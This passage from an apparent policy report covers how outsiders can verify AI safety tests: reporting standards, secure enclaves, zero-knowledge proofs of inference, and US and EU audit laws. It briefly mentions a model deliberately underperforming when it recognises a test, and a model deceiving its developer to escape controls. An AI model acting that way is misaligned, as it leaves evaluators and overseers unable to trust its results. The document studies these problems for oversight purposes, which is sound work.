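All these figures assume the trials are independent. But the company's 500 trials might consist of 50 questions asked ten times each, and all ten failures might come from one question. The company would then have tested only 50 questions and found one that fails. Counting each question as one trial gives an interval of about 0.4 to 10.5 percent. An outsider with the company's logs would notice the pattern and could use part of the quota to repeat that question.

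### What companies should report

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities, developed with advice from 23 experts. It has 28 criteria, some of which are alternatives, such as those for grading by people or by a model. Companies should report the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, the number of runs and the uncertainty of the result. If a model graded the answers, they should say whether anyone compared its grades with those of people or other automatic graders. They should also state what result would have proved their conclusion wrong and how long they had to interpret the results before release.

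STREAM does not require companies to publish their logs or full test sets. McCaslin and colleagues stress that it assesses the quality of the reporting, not of the test, so a company could get full marks for a clear account of a bad test.

Reed and colleagues, who had all worked on STREAM, applied it to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two analysts usually judged each test separately, and the group then settled disagreements and asked the companies for comments. They found that 16 of 23 criteria were at least partly met in at least one report, but the best account of any single test met only about half of the criteria that applied to it. None of the reports gave an example question, full details of how the testers had drawn out the model's abilities, or a concrete result that would have disproved the conclusion.

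The companies could have learned from one another. Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals for the virology test, which the other two companies did not, but it compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The original chart showed that the model had improved, but not that it already matched specialists.

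All three reports predate STREAM, and the scores are weak evidence of how companies report in late 2026. Even full compliance with STREAM would not always make a test repeatable, because results may depend on private models, software or questions, as McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge.

### Publishing test questions or keeping them secret

Publishing test questions lets other people repeat a test and find its faults, but the questions can end up in training data or help attackers. Keeping them secret avoids these problems, but then readers can't tell what a score means. For example, Anthropic's report on Opus 4 included a private test of 33 "Bioweapons knowledge questions", and Reed and colleagues could not tell whether these asked for simple facts or for reasoning and planning.

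The simplest compromise is to release part of the test. One example question with a sample answer, with dangerous details removed if necessary, shows what kind of questions the test contains and how hard they are. But a company that picks its own example can choose an unusually good one, so an outsider should pick it at random. The test's owner can also publish questions after replacing them with new ones.

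Published hashes, which Anthropic used for its unpatched software flaws, can also prove that nobody changed the questions after seeing the results. Before the test, the tester adds a long random string to each question, hashes each combination and publishes the list of hashes. The tester can later reveal any question with its string for readers to check. Without the string, someone could guess the wording of a short question and confirm the guess by hashing it. A tester could still prepare several lists and mention only the one that gave a convenient result. Depositing a single list with an outside body beforehand prevents this.

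A trusted holder can keep the full set and run it on request. McCaslin and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for company reports, in which the company leaves out sensitive details, shows them to an independent body such as a government institute, and prints a statement from that body. Other readers must then trust the holder to be both competent and honest.

Anyone who holds test questions and sends them to a hosted model reveals them to the company being tested. Cryptography does not automatically prevent this. *NanoZK* (2026) describes a proof system that hides a model's weights from auditors, but the company running the model still sees every prompt in plain text.

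Some companies promise not to store test questions. OpenAI, for example, has offered evaluators "zero-data retention" where they needed it, but customers can't normally check that a provider keeps such a promise. *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* (Kang, 2026) says that the security company Dragos reported privacy failures at several AI providers in November 2026, including failures affecting requests marked for zero retention. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers, then withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 of the services it lists. A careful holder of test questions should therefore assume that a question may have leaked once a company's servers have received it, and keep some questions back for later tests.

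### Running the test in a secure enclave

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that keeps data hidden even from the machine's owner. An evaluator and a company can use one to run a secret test on a secret model:

1. They agree on a test program, inspect its source code and calculate a hash of the finished program.
2. The machine loads the program into memory that the chip encrypts, so that neither its owner nor its other software can read it.
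3. The chip hashes what it has loaded and signs the result with a key from the manufacturer. It includes a random number from the evaluator, which shows that the signature is new. This signed statement is called an attestation.
4. The evaluator and the company check the signature and compare the hash with the one they calculated.
5. The company sends its weights and the evaluator sends the questions, both encrypted so that only the program in the enclave can read them.
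6. The program runs the test and releases only what they agreed on, such as the score and a hash of the weights.

The hash of the weights lets a later tester confirm that the model is the same. If the program also includes the system prompt and filters, the attestation covers them too. The code inspection in the first step is essential because the chip would also attest to a program that secretly copied the questions.

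Running a model in an enclave slows it only slightly. In 2024, engineers at Phala Network, which sells enclave computing, tested open models of up to 70 billion parameters on NVIDIA's H100, a chip widely used for AI. The enclave usually slowed the models by less than 7 percent, and the largest hardly at all.

However, users of an enclave have to trust its hardware. Song objects that attestation shifts trust to the chip maker's keys and internal software, and works only on certain chips. Physical attacks are a particular concern in an audit because the company under test may own the machine. In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail. They connected equipment costing less than $1,000 between a processor and its memory, extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD enclaves, and could then forge Intel attestations. An audited company could do the same in its own data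 centre, so a machine at a neutral site would be safer.

### Proving which model answered

A cryptographic proof can remove the need to trust the hardware. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here, the statement is that a particular model gave a particular output for a particular input.

The company first publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint that fixes the model's weights without disclosing them. After the model answers a question, the company's software recomputes the answer and commits to a record of every intermediate number. These numbers must satisfy a huge set of equations, one for each small step of the calculation. The software combines the equations into a few by multiplying them by random numbers derived from the committed record. The company cannot predict the random numbers before committing to the record, so a single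 false equation would almost certainly make the combined equations fail. The person checking the proof needs to examine only the combined equations and a few random places in the record, and random masking hides the actual values.

Until recently, such proofs were too slow for large models. Solberg mentions an earlier system that took just under fifteen minutes to prove each answer from models of up to 13 billion parameters. In February, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) still called such proofs infeasible for large models and proposed checks that need less computation.

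In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presented FlashProve, a provable inference prototype that Anthropic built with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare. The team tested it on Meta's open model Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses about 17 billion for each token. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that one H100 can prove about 110 tokens per second. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that the only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens.

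The commitment takes about 39 minutes to compute and can then be used for roughly 16 million requests. Anyone can check a proof in about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor. Producing proofs still takes 72 to 94 times as much computing time per chip as running the model normally.

Solberg's competing system, Sable, can prove an entire reply of a 32-billion-parameter model, including where the model stopped and how it chose among probable words. A proof for 4,096 tokens takes 92.5 seconds and costs 6.4 cents. But Sable does not hide the weights completely, and a closed model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs, so Solberg recommends it for models with open weights. Attestable, a start-up that also works on such proofs, announced $20 million in funding in August. It still labels its speed figures as alpha results, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*.

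| | Enclave on an H100 | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model tested | 70 billion parameters | 400 billion, about 17 billion in use at a time | 32 billion |
| Extra computing | Usually under 7 percent | 72 to 94 times normal running | 41 to 50 times running its own integer version |
| Longest text | Same as the model's | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Size of one proof | Very small | About 19 MB | About 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
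| Hides the weights | Yes, if the hardware is secure | Yes | No |
| What runs | The normal model | An integer copy | An integer copy |

Both proof systems work on a copy of the model that calculates with whole numbers, because the equations need exact values and normal AI chips round their results. On two sets of text, the most probable next token from FlashProve's copy differed from the 16-bit original's at 6.8 and 9.4 percent of positions, and Sable's differed at 13.7 percent. Solberg found that the copies of two other models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. Neither test measures whether a model refuses dangerous requests, so an auditor could not assume that the copy is as safe as the original.

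A company could avoid the mismatch by selling the copy itself, with some loss of accuracy. Song instead proposes proving random samples of the original model's calculation and accepting small rounding differences. But with the default thresholds, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. That might be acceptable to a customer who suspects the provider of using a cheaper model, but it is little use to a safety tester, because changing one sentence can turn a dangerous answer into a refusal. Lowering the limit from half to a tenth increases the number of samples needed from 315 to 2,073.

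### What a proof leaves open

By default, FlashProve proves only the single most probable token after a given text. That would be enough for a multiple-choice test with single-letter answers. Proving the company's 500 trials for a model like Maverick would take at most about 80 minutes on one H100. The proofs would take up about 9.4 gigabytes, and an auditor could check them all in under two and a half hours. FlashProve can also check every token of a stored reply, but by a looser rule. According to Solberg, this check does not cover random sampling or detect whether someone has cut the reply short.

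Proving the results of long tests with tools is not yet practical. At 110 tokens per second, proving the 100 million tokens that the UK institute allowed for one simulated attack would take more than ten days. Such tests also require contexts longer than FlashProve's limit of 1,024 tokens.

The software could also contain mistakes. Anthropic wrote machine-checked proofs that the protocol is sound, but according to Pogorelec, Anthropic does not guarantee that its paper, the checked protocol and the running code match. It released the code so others could look for discrepancies.

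Even a flawless proof shows only that the committed model gave this output, not that the test was a good one. OpenAI could have proved every answer behind the two scores of 59 percent in the virology test, and readers would still have missed the difference between o1 and o3. If a model deliberately gives a weak answer because it recognises a test, the proof of that answer is still valid. The company could also run a test twenty times and present proofs from only the best run. To prevent this, the evaluator would have to register the questions and the number of trials beforehand and require proofs from every trial. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) proposed bundling the proofs for a whole data set into a certificate of a model's score.

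A proof of the test results also does not show that customers get the model that was tested. Constantin reports that Anthropic wants evaluators to be able to confirm this. To make that possible, the company must also prove some of the answers it gives to customers. Checking answers at random would reduce the number of proofs needed. If a company secretly used another model for 5 percent of its answers, an auditor who demanded proofs for 59 randomly chosen answers would have about a 95 percent chance of catching at least one. This works only if an honest company can always produce the proof, and Song points out that it may fail to do so if its normal model and the integer copy disagree.

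A company could let two unconnected evaluators audit its restricted model without waiting for better proofs. It would keep one dated version available to both, and they would run the same questions from a registered list and exchange their logs. If they measured failure rates that differed by more than chance would explain, they could use the logs to look for the cause. They would still have to trust that the company had given them the version it actually uses, unless it also let them inspect its servers.

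## Audit and disclosure duties in the United States

When a company refuses to admit an auditor, outsiders can rely only on what the law requires it to publish or show to someone else. In the United States, those requirements come from state law, while the federal government relies on voluntary promises. California and New York require developers of the most advanced models to publish documents about risk. Illinois will also require a yearly outside audit from 2028, though the company chooses the auditor. None of the three states gives uninvited researchers a right to test a model.

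### What three states require

California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025). Its findings state that the law aims to increase transparency, and they leave safety partly to developers "taking due care" (California Legislature, *California SB 53*, 2025). New York followed with the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate), and Illinois with the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315 (Illinois General Assembly).

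All three laws cover companies that train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework, which the laws call a "frontier AI framework".

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
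|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the fullest duties | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | The same thresholds |
| What they must publish | Safety framework, reasons for changing it, and a report with each new model | The same | The same, with risk summaries in machine-readable form |
| Who may audit | No audit required | No audit required | A competent third party; neither side may have a financial interest in the other |
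| What the auditor may see | No right of access | No right of access | All materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, unredacted |
| What the public sees of the audit | Nothing | Nothing | A summary and a redacted report |
| What the company may withhold | Trade secrets and details that would harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security | The same | The same |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents to the state | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
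| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties on 1 January 2028 |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The same as New York |

*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, says that the Illinois Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but section 10(a) starts the duty to publish and follow a framework a year later. The audit duty starts on the same day as the framework duty, and the Act sets no deadline for finishing the first audit. An audit report covering a full year of compliance therefore could not appear before 2029.

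*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while government bodies verify their claims. So far, the law provides much more for companies' self-management than for government verification. According to the report, California will need to strengthen the organisations and methods that evaluate AI.

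### How the laws treat restricted models

The report that comes with each new model is the most useful of these documents for an outsider. In it, large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A company can put all this in its system card, as the law firm ZwillGen explains in its guide to SB 53.

The duty to publish a report depends on whether the company has "deployed" the model. New York and Illinois define deployment as making a model available to a third party for use, and exclude access given mainly for evaluation. California's definition is nearly identical. A company must therefore publish a report on a model it sells only to vetted customers, such as Mythos 5.2, but not on a model that only its own staff use.

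The developer must also send the state a summary of its assessments of the risks from using its models internally. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, notes that in California these summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. New York and Illinois have similar rules, and both exempt the summaries from public records requests, so the public learns the least about internally used models, which are also the hardest for outsiders to test.

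The laws do not specify how detailed a published summary must be. A company could comply by stating in one paragraph that it tested for biological risk, found the risk acceptable and used one outside evaluator. It would not have to give the number of trials, the settings or an example question, although the STREAM reporting standard includes most of these.

### What an outsider can do with the documents

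The state laws make some of developers' promises legally binding. When xAI released Grok 4 without a model card in July 2025, it broke at most its own draft policy. A large developer that did the same with a new frontier model in California today would break the law. Developers must also publish a justification within 30 days of materially changing a safety framework, so outsiders who compare dated versions can read the developer's reason for removing a threshold.

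A large developer can be fined for failing to follow the framework it publishes under the law, so breaking a promise that appears only in a separate document, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, may not lead to a fine.

The laws also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those a company made reasonably and in good faith. This rule could be hard to apply. For example, METR used private figures to find that Anthropic's August 2026 report understated how much AI had sped up the company's research. An outsider without access to those figures could not have shown this.

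Only the state attorney general can sue under the New York or Illinois law. Outsiders can send the attorney general evidence, and any member of the public can report a "critical safety incident". The state agency must review incident reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public.

The definition of such an incident is also narrow. It covers theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model if someone is killed or injured as a result, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This is the only category that requires no injury. If a researcher found a reliable jailbreak for weapons questions, it would usually not count as an incident, however serious the weakness.

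### The audit that New York dropped

The original March 2025 bill for New York's law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting when the law took effect. The auditor would have seen unredacted material, and the attorney general could have demanded the full report.

The March bill had two other provisions that would have helped auditors. One required companies to write their safety policies in enough detail for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether they had followed them. The other required companies to record their tests in "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure", and to keep those records for as long as the model was in use plus five years.

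The version of New York State Senate bill 6953-B that the legislature passed in June 2025 no longer included the audit duty or the rule about policy wording, but it still required repeatable test records. The governor signed the bill on 19 December 2025 but had negotiated changes, which became law on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Those changes replaced the whole text with one close to California's, removed the duty to keep test records, and cut the highest fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

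Even the June version would not have let an ordinary researcher repeat a test. It required companies to keep the records but did not require them to publish them, and it explicitly gave the attorney general access only to the safety policy. But the records would have existed if a court, a regulator or a later audit law had called for them. The final Act requires companies to keep, for five years, only the information they redact from published documents.

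California's bill changed similarly. A July 2025 California State Assembly committee analysis describes amendments that would have required annual third-party audits, but the enacted law does not require them. Illinois revived the idea in 2026, and parts of its audit clause closely follow the wording of New York's March bill, including the requirement that the lead auditor sign the report.

### How the Illinois audit will work

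Each year, a large developer must retain a third party to check whether it has complied with section 10 of the Act. Section 10 requires the developer to publish and follow a safety framework, report on new models and make no misleading statements. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. The developer may pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the findings.

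The company must show the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit. To protect its secrets, it can insist that the auditor read documents on its premises, take no copies and limit note-taking. The Act uses the word "materials" and does not mention the model, interviews with staff or the right to run tests. An auditor could argue that checking a company's claims about its safeguards requires access to the model. The company could reply that its own test records are enough. The Act does not specify who would settle the disagreement.

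The auditor then reports whether the company substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses its internal controls. The report must also explain the auditor's methods, list the people involved and disclose their conflicts of interest. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

Suppose a company promises in its framework to test every model for biological risk before release, then skips the test for one model. The auditor would have to report this as a material deviation, with the company's explanation, and the attorney general could seek a fine. If the company had promised testing only "as appropriate", the auditor might find that it had complied. The Act requires a framework to cover ten subjects but sets no minimum standard for most of them, so a company with a weak policy can still get a clean audit.

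Illinois gives auditors less control over publication than some evaluators have obtained by contract. The company redacts and publishes the report, and it may bind the auditor to confidentiality. It must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reasons for secrecy allow. But the auditor has no explicit right to object to a redaction or to tell readers that the conclusion depends on the missing text, as METR could in its November reports on Anthropic. The Act also appears to give state officials only the redacted version, whereas New York's March bill would have let the attorney general read the full report.

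The independence rule is also open to dispute because it bars an auditor with a "financial interest" in the company but does not define the term. Owning shares would clearly count. A business partnership, such as Accenture's with Anthropic, is a less clear case. Accenture could audit Anthropic under a narrow reading, since Accenture's income comes from its clients, but not under a broad one, since the partnership gives it a stake in Claude's success.

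A company that skips the audit can be fined up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit giving moderate assurance would cost at least $1 million, so the first fine alone would not make skipping the audit more expensive than doing it. Bad publicity could cost a company that sells to banks and governments far more than the fines.

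### A proposed stricter audit in New York

Andrew Gounardes, the state senator who sponsored the RAISE Act, introduced S10373 in May 2026 to restore the audit (New York State Senate, 2026). The bill would correct several weaknesses in the Illinois system. An outside "verifier" would report where a safety framework is too vague to check, whether the company's redactions are lawful, and whether its public statements conflict with the findings. The verifier, not the company, would publish the summary, and officials could inspect the unredacted report.

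According to the sponsor's memo, reproduced in Smith Moses' *Require Outside AI Audits*, the RAISE Act requires companies to follow their safety plans but provides no way to check that they do, and the attorney general may lack the resources to investigate every company. The sponsor's bill remained in committee. New York's legislative session ends with the year, so supporters would have to reintroduce it in 2027.

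### No duty to publish code or allow repeat tests

None of the three state laws requires a company to release safety code under an open-source or any other licence, so a company can comply with all of them while keeping its test software, test questions and classifiers secret. It can also publish its framework under ordinary copyright, since it must let people read the text but need not let them reuse it.

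The laws do not require reproducible tests either. The closest provision is the Illinois rule that risk summaries must be machine-readable, whose stated purpose in the Act is "to facilitate verification of model claims". Someone could collect the summaries of many models and compare them automatically, but the summaries contain no logs and cannot be used to rerun a test.

New York could go further without a new law. Section 1429 of the RAISE Act lets the state office in charge consider additional reporting or publication requirements that promote safety and transparency. The office could try to use this power to require companies to report test settings or numbers of trials, although a company might argue that the legislature did not intend such detailed requirements.

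None of these laws gives uninvited researchers access to models. They do not protect researchers' accounts from suspension or make companies answer their questions, though each developer must publish a way for people to contact it. The disclosure rules can help researchers choose what to test, but researchers still need the company's permission or a model they can buy.

### Who may call themselves an auditor

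Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but AI safety has no equivalent of the accounting rules that go by nearly the same name. Other states have begun with the auditors themselves, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* (October 2026).

| Measure | What it does | Status, according to the Transparency Coalition |
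|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Asks the Government Operations Agency to convene working groups on standards and procedures for auditors | Enacted in 2026 |
| California AB 1405 | Creates a state register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit | Enacted in 2026 |
| Virginia HB 797 | Tells a legislative commission to study the licensing of auditors and recommend a law | Enacted in 2026; a licensing bill could follow in early 2027 |

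The coalition campaigns for such laws, and its staff testified in favor of the California measures. In its summary, the coalition is optimistic about how quickly these laws will produce a working auditing profession. SB 813 starts a process for writing standards, and Virginia's law starts a study, so neither gives companies a list of approved auditors.

A public register lists who works as an auditor and could let a state remove someone who behaves badly. Accreditation differs in that an outside body checks whether an auditor is competent and impartial. A registered auditor could still know little about testing models for dangerous abilities.

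AB 1405 could also affect critics who have no contract with a company. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta are based in California, and so is METR. If the law defines an audit broadly, someone who compares a company's conduct with its safety framework and publishes the result as an "audit" might have to register first. A definition limited to paid work or legally required audits would not cover such critics. Until the state explains how it will apply the ban, an independent researcher in California would be wise to check the definition or call the work a review.

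New York's proposed S10373 would go furthest. It would require the state to accredit verifiers based on their expertise and how they handle conflicts of interest, and from 2029 companies could use only accredited verifiers. The state could also bar a verifier's staff from taking jobs at AI companies for a period after they leave. An auditor who hopes to work for a company has a reason not to offend it, a problem that this bar would address and that disclosure alone does not solve.

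Few people can both test an advanced model and examine a company's records, and many of them work for small non-profits. Strict accreditation could exclude these groups, while large consulting firms, which have compliance departments and often commercial ties to AI companies, could pass easily. Rules written in 2028 might also favour that year's testing methods. The bill partly addresses this by requiring the state to review its rules annually.

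### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed an accord with President Trump. It calls on the companies to monitor risks, set up internal controls, bring in outside auditors or evaluators, and have an independent board committee oversee the findings, but it gives no dates.

Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the White House published deadlines on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team that monitors model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim to" hold a meeting of the board committee.

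The promises are voluntary and set no deadline for finishing or publishing an audit. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract for a narrow review that starts in the summer. It is also unclear whether existing arrangements count. METR, for example, already examines Anthropic but takes no payment, so one could dispute whether Anthropic has "hired" it. An outsider checking the promise in January would need to ask each company for the auditor's name, the scope of the work and the expected date of a public report.

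Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the lack of rules for auditors a critical gap. The accord does not specify who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how auditors should handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai gives the example of a firm that helped design a company's safety controls, agrees to a narrow audit scope and then issues a favourable report on those controls. Customers might take that report as an endorsement of the whole system.

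Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, and would gain customers if companies had to use accredited auditors. The criticism of the accord's wording does not depend on that interest, and S10373's sponsor, who has no audits to sell, reached a similar view about New York's law. The proposed remedy deserves more caution, because accredited firms have long checked whether companies follow their procedures but do not learn from that work how to find out whether a model is hiding an ability. Desai accepts that neither assurance professionals nor technical evaluators are automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system.

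The accord still has some value for outsiders. Six competitors have publicly accepted the same dates, so a company that misses a date will stand out. The accord also covers companies in states that have no AI law, and its audits could begin a year before those in Illinois. But a company that leaves the accord or quietly narrows the scope of its audit does not break any audit law, and the White House has not announced a penalty.

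### Federal review and the FRONTIER Act

The federal government has another voluntary scheme. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) describes an executive order of 2 June that creates a framework for reviewing some frontier models before release. An earlier order by President Biden had required developers to share safety test results with the government, but Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. Under the new order, companies choose whether to take part. The reviews may inform officials, but they give other outsiders no right to see the evidence.

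The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bill in Congress with supporters in both parties, would require the largest AI companies to submit their models to independent audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported on 15 September that OpenAI supported parts of the bill, the first time the company had backed a federal mandate for outside assessment. The bill had not become law at that time. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse, and supporters would have to reintroduce it in the next one.

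A federal law could replace parts of the state systems. The Illinois Act lets a developer follow a federal law or guidance document instead, but only if the state has designated it and it requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those in the Act. The White House accord is very unlikely to qualify, because it requires nothing. Congress could also override the state laws with a weaker standard, and in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An Illinois audit report that outsiders plan to rely on in 2029 may therefore never appear.

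### What happened when New York City made audits compulsory

New York City's Local Law 144 has required audits of hiring software since July 2023 and is one of the few algorithm audit mandates with a track record. Employers that screen candidates with an automated tool must have an independent auditor test the tool every year for bias by sex and race. They must also post a summary of the results on their websites and tell candidates about the tool.

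The audit's main calculation is the "impact ratio." If a tool passes 60 percent of the men who apply and 45 percent of the women, the women's ratio is 45 divided by 60, or 0.75. US agencies that enforce employment law often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The city's law requires the employer to publish the ratio but does not prohibit using a tool that scores 0.75, although other discrimination laws still apply.

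For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for audit reports and notices to candidates. They found audit reports from 18 employers, fewer than 5 percent, and notices from 13. The other employers may still have complied with the law, since it applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and some may have used no such tool. An employer can also decide that its managers give the software's score too little weight for an audit to be required, and outsiders cannot check that decision. The study's title refers to this situation, in which the absence of documents does not reveal whether an employer is complying.

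Nearly all the audits the students found reported ratios above 0.8. These tools may have been fair, but employers with worse results also had a reason to stop using their tools or decide that the law did not cover them. Published audits are therefore a poor guide to how biased hiring software is in general.

Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed auditors and others who worked with the law for *Auditing Work*, also published in 2024. They concluded that the law had failed to create an effective audit regime. It did not clearly define which tools it covered or who counted as an independent auditor, so the industry largely settled these questions itself. Auditors also had trouble getting the data they needed from employers and software sellers.

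The state comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement in a December 2025 report. The responsible department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two about hiring tools in two years. When the comptroller's staff made test calls about such tools to the city's complaint line, three-quarters did not reach the right office. The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

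Illinois avoids the worst of these problems because its law depends on computing power and revenue instead of an employer's view of its own managers. The law covers only a few companies, which must file a statement with the state from January 2027. The state will publish their names, so anyone can notice if a listed company posts no audit report. A developer could still dispute how much computing power it used, but the largest companies would find it hard to argue that they are below the limit.

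New York City's problems with access and enforcement could recur in Illinois. In both places, the audited company chooses the auditor, and the public sees only what the company posts. The city's department had trouble recognising violations even though the required calculation was just one number divided by another. Officials in Illinois will have to judge, from a report that may be heavily redacted, whether an auditor examined enough evidence about a model the officials have never used. The state can charge developers for the cost of administering the Act, which could pay for technical staff, but the Act does not require it to hire any.

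## Audit powers and the open-source exemption in the European Union

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, can demand access to the model itself and fine a company that refuses, whereas American state officials will mostly see what companies and their auditors choose to show them. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, gives the Commission this power, which it has been able to use since 2 August 2026. Independent researchers still have to ask the company for access.

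The Act places the heaviest duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones. It presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, these providers must test their models, reduce the models' risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

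### What the Commission can demand

The Commission's AI Office supervises these providers. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls "technical compliance dialogues" the office's first tool of choice. If these dialogues are not enough, the office can formally request documents and information under Article 91 of the Act.

*Article 92*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, allows the AI Office to evaluate a model if the information it has gathered is insufficient to judge whether the provider complies. It may also do so to investigate systemic risks, in particular after a warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The Commission can request access through an API, the connection that programs use to query a model, or through other technical means, "including source code".

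The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted in July 2026, lets the Commission request access to the model's weights and the infrastructure that hosts it, along with the ability to inspect and change the system's state during a session. The Commission may also request access to everything the provider's own employees can use. The provider must not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation, and the Commission can require it to switch off logging of the evaluators' activity. Switching off logging would help evaluators keep their test questions secret, although the questions would still pass through the provider's machines if the test ran there.

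On paper, this access is at least as deep as METR's at Anthropic, and the company cannot end it at will. But Article 92 does not mention staff interviews or office visits. The AI Office can ask a company in writing who approved a release, but may find it harder to learn how the decision was really made.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out an evaluation, choosing them through an open call, from a standing list, or directly from the scientific panel. When it judges an expert's independence, it must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider, and any contracts between them over at least the previous 12 months. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce all have recent agreements with companies the Commission might investigate. The rule does not automatically exclude them, but a provider may send the Commission its objections to an expert.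 A company that signs agreements with most of the qualified evaluators therefore leaves the Commission fewer experts it can appoint without doubts about their independence.

The experts must keep business secrets confidential, and neither Article 92 nor the implementing regulation requires the Commission to publish an evaluation. The public could therefore learn less from an evaluation than from METR's redacted reports on Anthropic. The Commission's access to source code does not give anyone else a licence to read or run it.

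Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider if it shows that the provider intentionally or negligently broke the Act's rules, gave misleading information, ignored a required measure or refused access to a model. The maximum fine is 3 percent of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion would risk a fine of up to €600 million. By comparison, Illinois and New York can fine a repeat offender up to $3 million per violation.

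Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply. In urgent cases, where there is a risk of serious damage and the company appears to have broken the Act, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings.

### Who signed the code of practice

The Act states most of these duties in general terms. In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice, drafted by independent experts, that describes how companies can meet them. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

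Companies that did not sign the code must still obey the Act. In guidelines on these duties, the European Commission (2025) expects them to explain how their own measures achieve compliance, for instance by comparing those measures with the code point by point. It warns that they may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. For signatories, the Commission focuses on whether they follow the code, and it may take commitments they have carried out into account to reduce a fine. By not signing, Meta kept the freedom to choose its own methods, but it may have to give officials access to its models more often.

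### Outside evaluators under the code

The code's safety and security chapter requires independent outside evaluators to test each model with systemic risk, in addition to the company's own tests. The Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists two exceptions. A company does not need outside evaluators if it shows that the model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply with the code, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator.

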